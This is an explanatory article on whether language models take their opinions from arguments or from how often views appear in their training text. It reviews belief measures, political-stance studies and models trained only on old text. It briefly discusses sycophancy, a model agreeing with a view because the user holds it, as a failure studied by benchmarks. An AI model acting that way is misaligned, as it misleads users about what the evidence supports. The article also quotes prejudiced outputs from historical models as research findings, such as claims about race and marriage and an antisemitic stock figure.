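# Do language models adopt worldviews through argument or through pretraining exposure?

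## What would count as reasoning one's way to a view, for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them whether eating meat is wrong, whether God exists and whether taxes should rise. The models often answer, usually with reasons. A worldview is a set of connected positions on what is real, what people are like, what anyone can know and what matters. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure people's worldviews, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to models, as in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026).

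*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a dispute between researchers who credit models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. For opinions, the dispute is about whether a model that says eating meat is wrong has in any sense worked that out, or has just seen the sentence often enough to repeat it. Evidence can't bear on this question until it is clear how a model acquires a view, what it means for the model to hold it, and how an observer could tell a view the model worked out from one it repeats.

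### Three places where a view can enter

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. These weights change during training and stay fixed when people use the finished model.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain that learning to predict text involves learning about opinions as well as grammar and facts, because a model needs some representation of what a speaker believes and wants to continue a speech or a forum quarrel accurately.

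A base model has no single answer to whether eating meat is wrong, because it learns to continue all the vegan pamphlets, barbecue recipes, farming magazines, philosophy papers and comment threads in its corpus. It will probably continue the opening of an animal-rights leaflet by condemning slaughter, and it will continue the opening of a steakhouse review by describing the sirloin. It may well lean toward one view, though, and this shows when nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing.

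In post-training, developers turn the base model from a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. Marks and colleagues describe the result as the selection and refinement of one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the base model can write. Some developers write principles for that character in a document called a constitution. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution as an input to training, because developers sample principles from it when they generate the training data. Suppose raters prefer answers on meat that set out both sides. A model that leaned towards condemning meat after pretraining may then come to say that thoughtful people differ. A principle about care for animals could instead make the model more likely to condemn meat. The model doesn't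 need to encounter an argument in either case, since a reward makes one answer more likely than another without supplying a reason for it.

That leaves context, the text a model is given when it answers. It includes the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation, which might tell the model to act as a vegan nutritionist) and everything the user has typed or pasted. If a user pastes in an essay on pain in pigs and asks about meat again, the answer may change at once, but the model's weights stay the same and the next conversation starts without the essay. Lopez-Sola and colleagues rank interventions by depth on this basis, with prompts and conversations the shallowest, further training deeper, and pretraining the deepest. They expect the effects of deeper interventions to hold better, but offer this as theory.

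The distinction between argument and exposure does not match neatly with the distinction between context and pretraining. They seem to match because context is the only place where a model meets an argument roughly as a person in a discussion does, with a question already raised.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

A stated belief is the position a model expresses when asked, whatever its inner state. Most studies record stated beliefs, whether as a ticked box, a score from 1 to 7, or a sentence. A stated belief may not guide the model's other responses. For example, a model can say that eating meat is wrong and, two messages later, plan a week of pork dinners without mentioning the conflict.

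On the functional account of belief, a model believes something in so far as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour, so stating a view is not enough. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in this sense, and philosophers call the position interpretationism or interpretivism. On this account, the pork dinners count against the belief, while regularly suggesting lentils unasked or pointing out the gelatine in a recipe would count for it.

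Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this account into something they could measure. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a given player is the hidden werewolf in a party game, which way a social science experiment came out) and put sixteen different questions to each model about every case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case the researchers assumed a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, behind all sixteen answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j* the rule is:

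log-odds(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds(*z*), with β*ⱼ* greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, α and β determine the point at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and β determines how sharp the change is. Another assumption is that the answers are independent of one another once *z* is known, so any correlation between them must come from *z*. Smolin and Wilder then estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. No single number could do this if the answers were incoherent, but the estimate predicted the answers of the most capable models well.

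In each of those cases, however, a fact settles the question, such as whether the patient has the disease. No such fact settles whether eating meat is wrong, or at least none that an experimenter can look up, so the study supports the functional method more than it supports describing models as having moral beliefs.

Some philosophers would want more than prediction. *Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that a belief is defective if it is not true, a standard that does not apply to every internal representation. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see the systems as more human-like than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits models with "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that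 of a believer. This is the interpretivist definition of belief without the claim that this is what belief really is, so the term can be used without settling whether models have minds.

Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as Chalmers concedes; a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. Congdon (2025) raises a different objection in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A model's quasi-beliefs invert instantly when it is told to play a villain. Congdon argues that if one prompt can do that, "quasi-belief" describes a prediction about this particular context and not much of a psychological state.

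Whether a model's belief flips when it plays a villain depends on what is supposed to hold the belief. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes the model, an abstract function fixed by its architecture and weights, from its running instances, which change over a conversation. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation. On that view, the villain's thread and the ordinary assistant's thread hold different quasi-beliefs about meat, and neither has flipped. Similarly, when a model is reported to have "changed its mind" in a debate, the change is in the conversation and not in the weights. This leaves open whether the weights produce a lean that appears in most conversations, whoever starts them.

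### Origin and upkeep

Whether models adopt worldviews through argument or through exposure is two questions: what caused a model to hold a view, and what would change that view now.

How someone came to hold a view doesn't determine whether they would revise it in response to argument. A woman raised in a vegetarian household may never have chosen her view of meat, yet be ready to drop it if she learned that animals feel nothing. Her neighbour may have reached the same view through a philosophy book and now refuse to consider any objection. The same is true of models. Repetition in the corpus could give a model a lean against meat that it would still give up, within a conversation, when shown a good argument about oysters. A developer could also train a model on carefully argued essays until it condemned meat regardless of any counterargument. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether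 an unargued origin counts against a view. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which deals with the wider question of whether models have mental states, similarly distinguishes sceptics' etiological arguments, about how the behaviour came about, from their arguments about how robust it is.

Argument and exposure are hard to separate even as origins of a view, because the pretraining text includes arguments. It contains the philosopher Peter Singer's case against discrimination by species, along with objections, replies and student essays. The claim that eating meat is wrong often appears with reasons, and a model can absorb and reproduce both the claim and the reasons with as little weighing as it takes to repeat a proverb. Models also already know the standard puzzles of moral psychology and the commentary on the answers, according to an account in UAB Reporter (2026) of a road map for testing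 models' moral competence. An observer who sees a good moral argument therefore cannot easily tell whether the model reasoned about the problem or reproduced a pattern from its training data. Haas and colleagues, whose road map is summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), call this difficulty the facsimile problem.

Exposure to arguments might teach a language model more than their conclusions. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28, which it can do reliably only if it has learned long multiplication. If predicting the next line of a moral argument likewise takes some grasp of what follows from what, then pretraining could teach a way of weighing reasons as well as a set of opinions. A view could then be both absorbed and reasoned, so knowing that it came from pretraining would not settle whether the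 model reasoned its way to it. One would have to look at how the view affects the model's behavior.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell an absorbed view from a reasoned one:

1. Frequency: does the view follow how often it appears in the training text?
2. Reasons: does it change when someone gives good reasons, and resist bad ones?
3. Rewording: does it hold when someone asks the same question in other words?
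4. Dependence: do the reasons the model gives have any effect on its answer?

Only the frequency criterion concerns how a model came to hold a view. The others concern how the model maintains it, so a view could count as absorbed by the frequency criterion and reasoned by the others without contradiction.

If a model had simply absorbed a view, the view would track its frequency in the training text. If nine passages in ten treat meat as ordinary food, so would the model, and changing that proportion would shift its answer, whether or not the new passages contained any reasons. If the model had reasoned its way to the view, a position with few but able defenders would have more influence than its share of the text, and a thousand bare assertions would add little. Models' views on meat seem absorbed at first. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found that models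 condemned the use of animals for meat less often than their use for fur, much as people in Western cultures do. But on many questions the common view is also the well-supported one, so a match with the corpus can't show whether the model reasoned. Meat is a better test than most because eating it is common practice, while a good deal of published work in ethics opposes it. Even then, counting every mention of a view could mislead. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, trained small base models on short passages about animals and concluded that text asserting a position transmits it while text describing a scene does not.

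To pass the reasons test, a model must both accept good arguments and resist bad ones. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of contentious issues, counts a model as responsive to arguments if different sets of arguments draw different responses from it, so a model that gives in to anyone would pass. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) treats accepting good persuasion and resisting bad persuasion as two parts of one skill, and reports that training for either alone damages the other. Sycophancy is agreeing with a view because the user holds it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) adds that the strength of the reasons should matter, not who asserts them or how many do.

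If a model objects to eating meat because of suffering, and it reasoned its way to that view, good evidence that oysters cannot feel pain should lead it to exempt oysters. A user's remark that he is a chef and takes offence should not change its view. An absorbed view might stay fixed against every argument, or it might move as readily for the chef's remark as for the evidence. This test is hard to apply because someone must decide which reasons are good. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used trivia questions, which have known answers. Ethical questions have no answer key, but researchers can still compare how a model responds to a sound argument and to a flawed version of it. They can also vary details that plainly don't matter, such as whether someone deceives a spouse on a Monday or a Tuesday, an example from UAB Reporter.

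Rewording the question is the simplest test of whether a model reasoned its way to a view, and perhaps the easiest to over-interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the case for attributing beliefs and desires to a model depends on whether its outputs are stable enough. If a model has only absorbed associations between phrases, its answer may change with the wording, because "Is meat murder?" and "Is it OK to enjoy a steak?" resemble different kinds of text and each draws the reply that usually follows it. A reasoned view would stay the same when the wording changed or the format went from multiple choice to free text, and would shift only when the substance of the question did. But stable answers are weak evidence of reasoning, since a child can recite a catechism the same way every time. Smolin and Wilder note that people show framing effects too,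 so some inconsistency does not prove that a model has no view, though failing the test badly is still more informative than passing it.

To test whether a view depends on reasons, a researcher can study the model's own account of its reasoning, such as the chain of thought that many current models write before they answer. If the model had absorbed the view, the answer would be settled in advance, and the model would still say that eating meat is wrong after a researcher deleted its reasons or inserted a faulty step. If it had reasoned its way there, breaking a step on which the conclusion rests would change or at least weaken the conclusion. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers the hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism", that models pick up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning from post-training without the development that produces it in people. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation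 Analysis* (2026) proposes to expose such imitation by challenging particular inferences in a model's argument, where it expects imitated reasoning to fail. An effect of the reasons on the answer is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient. A paragraph about slaughterhouses may tilt the next sentence against meat simply because such sentences tend to follow such paragraphs. A researcher would also have to show that sound steps move the answer more than unsound ones of the same length and tone.

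## Do a model's opinions match the opinions in its training text?

If a model absorbs its opinions, they should follow the balance of views in its training text. Researchers first looked for this kind of effect in facts, because facts are easier to count and to mark right or wrong.

### Facts and how often they appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The largest model in the open BLOOM family got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. The questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant text in front of them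 did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the difference by training one model on a web corpus called C4 and another on C4 minus every document relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did clearly worse on questions for which many documents had been removed.

Newer work has put numbers on the effect. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against databases. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

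quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of weights in the model, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much the training text says about it. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Because *S* enters as a logarithm, going from 100 works to 1,000 adds as much to the total as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

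A model can get a question wrong even when it has stored the relevant fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They then tested whether the model could also answer plain questions about it. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. But without reasoning first, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting models reason before answering narrowed this gap.

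Those facts were fairly prominent, though. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure. Every model failed on 67–93% of them, depending on the language of the question. Models from different developers largely failed on the same facts, as one would expect if their corpora had the same gaps. Frequency still matters a great deal for nanochat, a model with a public corpus. In *NanoKnow* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate on questions with common answers as on questions with rare ones.

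If models recall opinions the way they recall facts, a model would give the common view when asked without context, even if it had also stored a rarer view and the arguments for it. It might give the rarer view only after further prompting or after reasoning through the question.

### Why counting mentions is not enough

The number of documents that mention a topic is a poor guide to which opinion a model will pick up, because a document that mentions immigration, for example, might take either side or none. Counts are more useful for facts, since a document that mentions Dante and Florence together usually supports the right answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted the documents in several public corpora that contained both the phrase "journalistic standards" and the name of a news outlet. The counts did not match the order in which models preferred the outlets.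 This isn't very surprising, since a writer can bring up an outlet's journalistic standards to praise them or to complain about them.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) made an early attempt to measure attitudes, using the sentiment of the text around a group's name. A model's answers to test questions showed a positive bias towards "Jewish" and a negative one towards "Arab". Sentiment in C4 was also more positive around "Jewish" than around "Arab", with a gap of 7.5%. The gap was 4.5% in C4's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. Unlike this kind of sentiment, which can attach to a single word, a position on migration policy may take a whole article to express.

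### Political text in three open models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured whole positions. They revised the study in 2026 to cover newer models. They needed models whose developers had published the training text, which most commercial developers have not done, so they chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. These models have 7 to 12 billion weights, and their corpora do not overlap. Of the three, only OLMo 3 has public data for both pretraining and post-training.

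The researchers randomly sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding the code and mathematics sections. Two language models then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents were not political, and they included cancer studies, sports reports and family dramas.

Politically engaged documents made up about 5.4% of the pretraining text on average and about 2.5% of the post-training text, but those in the post-training text were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 in the corpus for the last part of OLMo 3's pretraining to 6.29 in the example answers used at the start of its post-training.

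To test which opinions the models express, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. The researchers wrote each statement in six versions, including a negated one and one with the meaning inverted, and combined these with twelve instructions. They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 resulting prompts, or 2,160 answers per statement, and grouped the statements under eight policy issues.

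### The stance score

For each issue, the researchers also needed one number for the text. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed the policy, and the stance score is:

stance = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

Suppose 600 documents discuss public healthcare, and 300 support expanding it, 100 oppose expanding it, and 200 take no side. The score leaves out the 200 neutral documents, so it is (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5. The score would still be 0.5 with only 30 documents in support and 10 against, because it measures the balance of opinion, not the amount of text. A score of 1 means that every document that takes a side supports the policy, and −1 means that they all oppose it.

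A model's score uses the same range and is based on whether the model agrees or disagrees with the statements. If 90 out of 100 answers favoured expanding healthcare and 10 opposed it, the model would score 0.8, which would mean it held the view more consistently than the documents did.

With eight scores for the text and eight for the model, Ceron and colleagues could compute a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The results at each stage were:

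| Model | Training text | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base model | Main pretraining corpus | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| OLMo 3, base model | Corpus for the last part of pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| OLMo 3 after training on example answers | Example answers | 6.29 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| OLMo 3 after training on preferences | Preference data | 4.47 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |
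| OLMo 3, finished assistant | Preference data | 4.47 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |
| Falcon 2, base model | Pretraining corpus | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| Pythia, base model | Pretraining corpus | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |

The last stage of OLMo 3's training used mainly mathematics and code, so the finished assistant shares a row of data with the stage before it. The average correlation is 0.88, and every correlation except Pythia's is statistically significant.

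Most of the models favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics, budget cuts and restrictions on migration. OLMo 3 stayed on the same side of each issue throughout training, and post-training changed only how strongly it leaned. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between text and opinions is already there by the end of pretraining. That seems right for this model, but its pretraining and post-training data both leaned left, so we can't tell from it how far post-training could move a model if the post-training data leaned the other way.

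### What eight issues can show

Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Suppose the text scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three policies and the model scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, even though support for each policy is much stronger in the model's answers than in the text. So a correlation of 0.9 does not mean a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus.

Each correlation is also based on only eight issues, and with eight points it has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Falcon 2's interval runs from 0.46, a moderate correlation, to 0.98, a nearly perfect one, although Ceron and colleagues call their intervals tight. The eight issues are not independent, since people and documents that favour more welfare tend to favour more environmental protection too.

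A bigger problem is how the issues divide. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four. A left-leaning model and a left-leaning corpus will therefore tend to have positive scores on the same four issues and negative scores on the rest, which by itself produces a high correlation. Based on the document counts that Ceron and colleagues publish for Falcon 2's corpus, an imaginary respondent who took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal force would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus, compared with 0.88 for Falcon 2 itself.

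The correlation may thus reflect little more than a shared lean to the left. The exposure account predicts that shared lean, but it also makes the more demanding prediction that we can tell from the training text which left-wing positions a model holds firmly and which it holds weakly. The results on law and order are some evidence for this, since most of the corpora leaned only weakly and so did most of the models. Pythia's result on migration is evidence against it. Its corpus had 459 documents for restrictions and 533 against, a stance score of −0.07, yet Pythia alone leaned slightly towards restrictions.

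It is also hard to say that a model matches its own corpus in particular, because the four pretraining corpora are so similar. Their stance scores correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of Falcon 2's and Pythia's corpora at 0.997, so Falcon 2 would presumably have matched Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. Kandpal and colleagues had found something similar for facts: the same questions tended to have plenty of support, or very little, in different corpora. Perhaps this similarity is why models from different developers hold such similar opinions. But it also rules out the most useful comparison, between a model trained on a left-leaning corpus and one trained on a right-leaning corpus.

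### Unsteady answers and biased labels

Base models are poor at answering questions. Pythia often gave no valid answer. It had no significant stance on four of the eight issues, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 had none on two. Noise like this usually lowers a correlation, so Pythia's 0.66 might understate how closely its leanings follow its corpus, or there might be little to find.

Answering habits cause a different kind of error. All the models tested on the full *MillStone* benchmark took the "pro" side of contentious issues more often than the "con" side when given no arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 78.8% of the time. This may reflect a tendency to say yes, which need not come from opinions in the corpus. The negated and inverted statements in the study by Ceron and colleagues help detect a model that agrees with everything, but they can't correct for every such habit.

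Language models produced the labels, which raises a more serious doubt. Suppose the labelling model favours free childcare and tends to read ambiguous articles about nurseries as supporting it. The corpus's score would then shift towards the labelling model's opinion, and other language models that share this opinion would seem to match the corpus. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) raises a related concern, that a model with a fixed ideological bias can under-represent some viewpoints when it labels political text.

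Ceron and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. Two people who read 200 documents agreed with each other moderately well, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.81 out of 1 against their final labels on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This overall score does not show whether the mistakes favour one side, but the left-right labels were also compared with people's existing ratings of news articles. The labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. The true skew to the left may therefore be larger than reported.

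The researchers also estimated the skew from the web addresses of news outlets, without using a model to judge each article's leaning. Between 80% and 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers counted only documents that the labelling models had already marked as left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were left-leaning.

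### Text against public opinion

Even with perfect labels, text and model could agree because both reflect something else, such as public opinion. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared models with both the public and the corpora. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases, for each of which political scientists had already surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 people. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. The Court said they could not, and 77.4% of Republicans agreed, compared with 29% of Democrats.

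Xu and colleagues put each case to eight models 30 times, in six formats. They then searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from the case, and had Llama 3 70B grade each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). For each case, this gave them a level of support among the models, the documents and the survey respondents.

The opinions of two versions of an earlier OLMo correlated with those in their pretraining corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both versions matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey respondents, and so did GPT-4o, whose training data is not public. This suggests that a shared left lean does not fully explain the match with the corpus, because the models would then have resembled Democrats about as much as they resembled Dolma, and they resembled Democrats less.

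The result does not hold for every model. Llama 3 70B's opinions correlated at 0.53 with the closest available stand-in for its training corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats' opinions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with the corpora, perhaps because much of its training text was not in English. T0 correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, though the test did not show that it was closer to the public than to the corpora.

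Some of the earlier doubts also apply here. Most of the models matched three of the corpora, whether or not they were trained on them. Llama 3 70B graded the documents and was also one of the models tested. Its grades correlated with human ones at 0.68, so its own opinions may have affected them. In Dolma, the number of documents per case ranged from 57 to 2,005. Xu and colleagues found no link between OLMo's opinions and its post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues report high correlations. The missing link means little, because at most 15 of the 32 cases appeared in OLMo's post-training data.

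Public opinion is one possible third factor, but the strength of the reasons for a view matters more to the question of argument versus exposure. The common view is often also the well-supported one, so good reasons could have led both the writers and the model to the same view. Kandpal and colleagues could rule out this kind of explanation for facts because they deleted documents and retrained the model. Ceron and colleagues and Xu and colleagues didn't change the training text, so their correlations are consistent with either argument or exposure.

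## What happens when the pretraining text is changed?

To test whether pretraining text causes a model's opinions, researchers have to change the text, train a model on it and ask the model for its views. One drastic change is to leave out everything written after a certain date. If models get their views from their training text, a model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier should express the views of people who wrote in that period, including some that are now widely considered unacceptable.

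Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that telling a modern model to write as if it were 1913 works poorly, though it would be far cheaper than training a model on text from the period. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written mostly placed the continuations around the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty sample passages helped no more than showing it one. A small model called GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, came much closer to the period's style but was less coherent.

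Further training on period text worked better than prompting. The retrained model's answers fooled the dating program, but expert readers were harder to fool. Given four answers to a question, one from a real book of the period, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. Many questions were on topics where attitudes have changed as well as facts, so the test covered more than style. The results suggest that some of what a model learns in pretraining survives both a prompt and a small amount of retraining.

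### Models that have read only old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, the largest model of this kind with published details. It was trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because the American public domain ended there. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on books from Harvard's library. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small Polish models, trained mainly on old periodicals for about $104.

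| Model | Weights | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

All four models are small by current standards, and too little text survives to make them as large as the leading models. Much of that text also contains transcription errors because it comes from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

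A training cutoff sets the latest date a model can know about, but the model may answer as if it were living much earlier. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the history newsletter Res Obscura asked Talkie "what year is it?" a hundred times, and the median answer was about 1860. When asked about itself, Talkie usually described a man, often a Londoner, with a job such as physician or journalist. These are roughly the people who got into print, so if Talkie has absorbed anyone's worldview, it is theirs rather than that of the public of 1930.

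### How later text gets in

Later text is hard to keep out of a training corpus. Levine and colleagues filtered theirs for anachronisms, but Talkie's output still correctly identified the president of the United States in 1936 and included some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to publications that libraries date by their first issue. A series on American mineral resources began in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter and exposed the model to the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An early version also produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

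The worst case is a Chinese model whose training text was supposed to stop at 1840. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644 but included some from the twentieth century. Liu had to redate almost ten thousand books and retrain the model.

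Kocur removed 3,733 documents from the Wieszcz-XIX corpus and estimates that later text still makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of it, not counting any that the checks missed. Much of the later text known to remain is translations, because a library may file a nineteenth-century novel under its author's period even when the translator worked in the 1930s.

Post-training is a second way modern attitudes can enter the model. No transcripts of conversations with an assistant exist from 1913, so Levine and colleagues made their first training examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score Talkie's answers, and conversations with another Claude model for the final round of training. The scores were for following instructions, but they could still favour modern attitudes without anyone intending it. Levine and colleagues accept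 that this stage shapes Talkie anachronistically. For example, an earlier version used bulleted lists after this training.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer into TypewriterLM's post-training data only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The resulting assistant is less fluent but better for studying what the old text alone produces.

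### Checking the cutoff by surprise

To check a cutoff, researchers measure how much descriptions of historical events surprise the model. A text is surprising if the model gave it a low probability:

surprise = −log₂ *p*(text) / length of the text in bytes

Here *p*(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole description, and in English a byte is usually one character. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Over 100 characters, that difference makes the description of a later event about a hundred billion times less probable. For Talkie, the figure rose from 1.14 to 1.61 across its cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise for events in the early twentieth century.

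Luo and colleagues also tested the models on 1,744 events. By the stricter of two marking schemes, the best version of TypewriterLM was correct on 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, but on only 6.2% of those before it. A model that recalls so few earlier events could have been trained on a fair amount of later text without the test revealing it. Talkie is a better test, since its chat version was correct on 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones by the strict scheme, or 0.9% of the later ones by the looser scheme.

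Kocur tested vocabulary instead of events. For the largest Wieszcz-XIX model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on period words, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. When prompted with the fall of the Berlin Wall, the Wieszcz-XIX model dated the event to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

None of these checks is precise. Liu found that adding later court records to a corpus lowered a model's surprisal on later events, as expected. But the measure also depended on which sources were in the training data, and it could not identify an exact year. The tests also missed late material that Liu had found by searching the corpus. The problem is worse for opinions, because a leaked attitude has no date attached. If Talkie generated a statement that wives should be free to work, the view could come from a feminist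 of 1910 or from a stray document of 1970. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss leaks of later social values.

### What the models say about race, women and religion

Most of what has been published about these models' views consists of examples. Talkie's answers in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) are among the clearest. It called the death penalty for murder justifiable because the crime is so dreadful, and spanking because it stops a child from doing worse. It called marriage between people of different races unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Res Obscura reports that a question about the distant future produced an answer about Heaven and the end of earthly things, whereas a modern model would more likely mention technology or the climate.

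Examples like these show what a model can produce but not how often it does so, a distinction Kocur makes. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", one Wieszcz-XIX model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the antisemitic press. Because that heading was likely to prompt such a column, Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 openings that named no group. The model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of the continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate held for all 320, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced.

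That is one of the few measured results on prejudice in such a model, but it is imprecise. Three cases out of 32 are compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of seven. Kocur also used five modern language models as judges, and their rates differed by a factor of more than six, so an automated count would have depended mostly on the choice of judge. A comparable figure for a modern Polish model would also make this one easier to interpret.

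Some indirect evidence suggests that Talkie's outlook differs noticeably from a modern model's. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before and afterwards, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who had talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who had talked to GPT-5.5. Several wrote that the conversation had made them think about how little freedom women had. But the participants knew they were talking to a model of the past, and they tended to ask it about the subjects on which they expected its views to shock them.

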